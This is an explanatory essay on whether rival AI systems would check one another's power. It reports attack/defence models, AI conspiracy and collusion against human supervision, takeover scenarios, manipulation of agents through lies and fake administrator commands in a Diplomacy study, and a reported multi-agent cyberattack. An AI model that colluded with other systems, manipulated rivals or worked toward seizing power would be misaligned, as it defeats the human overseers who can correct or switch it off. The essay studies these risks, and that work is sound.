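Having more AI systems raises the chance that at least one shares humanity's values, but how much depends on how independent their values are. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing them, the chance that at least one of ten independent systems does is about 65 per cent. But developers use similar methods and copy one another, so their systems may turn out well or badly together. If they always did, the chance would stay at 10 per cent however many systems there were.

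### Attack, defence and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether one system would end up alone. The model compares the time the leading system needs to prepare an attack, the time a follower needs to prepare a defence, and how far the follower lags behind. An attack is anything that permanently disables a system whose defence isn't ready. Both systems take equally long to become capable of attacking or defending, so that period cancels out, and the leader wins if

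attack time < defence time + lag.

Suppose the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and the follower needs 20 to prepare a defence. A follower 5 days behind will be ready on day 25 and survive, but one 15 days behind won't be ready until day 35, 5 days too late.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with guesses, and the result depends almost entirely on them. In one example, the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, and the chance that one system prevails is at least 92 per cent. In another, an attack takes about ten times as long as a defence and twice as long as the lag, and the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

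Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, which gives a rough idea of the lag. If two rivals were that far apart, the follower would survive only if an attack took longer than four months plus the time the follower needed to prepare its defence. The leading companies have usually been less than four months apart.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect defence to take longer than attack, at least when neither side invests much. Their evidence comes from cybersecurity. Suppose a system has ten security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is only a one-in-ten chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender can find nine of the ten, that chance rises to nine in ten. So defenders may gain the advantage as both sides invest more.

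More rivals make domination harder, because the leader has to beat all of them and divide its resources between the attacks. If it had an 80 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals, and the results were independent, it would beat all five only about a third of the time. The results might not be independent, because rivals running on the same operating system or in the same data centres could share a flaw. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, since an unseen leader may already be preparing an attack.

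Each system in the model defends itself without allies, which is internal balancing. Cooperation could still help the weaker systems. In the example above, the system 5 days behind has a working defence on day 25. If it shared that defence with the system 15 days behind, and installation took two days, both would be ready by day 27 and the attack would fail against both.

### How AI systems differ from states

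Defeated states often fight again, as Austria repeatedly did against France. A disabled AI system might never come back, so a coalition of AI systems might get only one attempt to stop the strongest. The number of AI systems is also a weaker guide to the number of independent actors than the number of states is. Thousands of copies of one model could share a single set of aims, while two versions of the same product might have reason to fear each other if an update had given them different aims.

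Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AI systems will not settle their conflicts by bargaining. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational states may still fight if each has reason to misrepresent its strength, or if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. A follower that makes concessions to the leader strengthens the leader, which can still attack later.

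AI systems might overcome these obstacles better than governments can. One system might let another inspect its code, or they might build a new system together with the power to enforce their agreement. Both ideas are speculative, and a system could let a rival inspect code that it does not run.

If such promises did work, the leader might be able to avoid a coalition. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide and a war would destroy 20. The leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80, so war is worth 56 to it and 24 to the others. Any deal that gives the leader between 56 and 76 is better than war for both sides. But firm promises would also make it easier for the others to form a coalition, so it is unclear whether such promises would lead to more balancing or less.

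The same abilities would help AI systems conspire against people. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that superintelligent systems could not openly strike a deal under human supervision, but that each might infer that the others reason as it does, predict that they would join a conspiracy if it did, and act accordingly. The argument assumes that very capable systems would reason similarly, and that each would trust this inference enough to risk being wrong.

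Pessimists often take coordination between AI systems for granted too. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Holden Karnofsky assumes, in the essay it discusses, that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. Someone who thinks AI systems will be too divided to conspire against humanity should also doubt that they would unite against a leading AI.

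### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to put language models into conflicts with one another. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 20 for each model in each of four versions of the game. In each round every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The best outcome for a player was attacking a passive opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive.

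| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two players, told there were ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two players, able to send public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Chupilkin links the increase with three players to the theory that systems with several great powers are less stable. Part of the increase may come from having one more player who could attack. If two players attack independently and 65 per cent of their games end in an attack, each attacks about 41 per cent of the time. Three such players would produce an attack in about 79 per cent of games, even if they were no more aggressive. This comparison is rough because the players' choices were not really independent, since about half of the attacks in the two-player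 games were simultaneous.

The game tests the security dilemma, in which states arm or strike because they fear one another. It does not test balancing, because the players are equals and cannot form alliances. The messages reduced conflict even though they were not binding, which suggests that models can cooperate without enforceable promises. That could help them conspire as well as keep the peace.

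*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that language models generally play tit-for-tat in repeated games and rarely betray a partner first. This seems to conflict with Chupilkin's results, where most attacks in the basic game came in the first round, but an attack in his game ends the interaction, so nobody can retaliate later. The survey also describes negotiations in which one greedy agent pushed the others towards compromise or coalition. This is closer to balancing, although the greediest agent may not be the strongest.

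*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) used a more realistic setting, the Greenland dispute. It had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games to test whether an alliance can restrain its strongest member when each of the others would prefer somebody else to confront it. All eight models became more aggressive when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. Instructions that stressed Greenland's right to decide its own future brought aggression back down to near its usual level, at least in the English games. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9 per cent of the usable games.

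These games include a powerful state pressing a weaker one, but the models were playing governments described in their training data. Their choices show how they predict Denmark or Canada would act, and perhaps how sensitive they are to wording, so the games are weak evidence about whether an AI system would resist another AI system to protect its own aims. Aggression is also a poor measure of balancing, because a country can escalate without helping anyone.

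The board game Diplomacy comes closer. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War, make agreements that nothing enforces, and then move simultaneously. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested language models as France in 20 games each, against six copies of a small model. The other players regularly rated France on a scale from ally to enemy, and their ratings usually became less friendly as its army grew.

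Balance-of-power theory would predict this fall in the ratings, but Duffy and colleagues were mainly measuring how well models play. The ratings record attitudes but don't show whether the other players attacked the leader together. The ratings might also have fallen because France had been taking its neighbours' territory, whatever the size of its army. OpenAI's o3 model typically built a large army and stayed on good terms with the other players.

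In another experiment, every other player initially regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey tried to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best of the other methods, and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. The targets were copies of one small model, and more capable systems might be harder to fool. But if a leading AI could manipulate its rivals this way, it could divide them far more easily than Bismarck could with his wedge strategies.

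In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of the same model a common fund that could partly refill after each round. With four equal players, the fund usually survived all 12 rounds. In other versions, one player moved last, after seeing what the others had taken, and in some of these it could take everything that was left. In the versions with a last mover, the fund's survival rate fell by as much as 87.3 per cent, and the group's total earnings by as much as 73.5 per cent. This supports the premise that a dominant system can leave others worse off, but it does not test whether they would combine against it, because the weaker players chose separately and could not see one another's decisions.

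*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies whether language model agents would stay in their alliances or prefer to move, but none of the alliances forms to resist a stronger agent. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of one company's agents had acted together in a cyberattack, but this does not show how rivals would behave.

A direct test would need several different models of unequal strength, including a leader that would become unstoppable if nobody opposed it. The others would have to be free to resist it, join it or wait, and would need something to lose if it won. None of these experiments has all these features.

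### Whom a balance would protect

Even if AI systems did stop one another from dominating, they might do it at people's expense, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when they divided Poland. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that negotiation depends on a balance of power, since two parties that can destroy each other both have a reason to compromise, and that reason disappears once one side can safely destroy the other. The paper compares advanced AI to an invasive species, because developers design it to do what people now do. On this view, people also have to be strong enough to count in the balance among AI systems.

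Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose ten equally strong AI systems hold 90 per cent of all power, and people hold the other 10. If one system shares human values, it and the people together have 19 per cent. If the other nine systems split five against four, the two sides have 45 and 36 per cent, so that 19 per cent can decide which side wins. If the nine split six against three, the larger side has 54 per cent and doesn't need their support.

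People now have much more than a tenth of the power. They own the data centres, supply the electricity and can switch systems off. They can also reward a system that exposes another's plot, which would make conspiracies riskier to join. These advantages will shrink if people give AI more control of the economy and the armed forces.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of a long struggle between evenly matched systems. They prefer many systems to one partly because they think lasting conflict is not too likely. They think encouraging more companies to build powerful AI would probably shorten the lag between rivals, and so make it harder for one system to dominate. But it would also make it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking systems, or to detect and disable them all.
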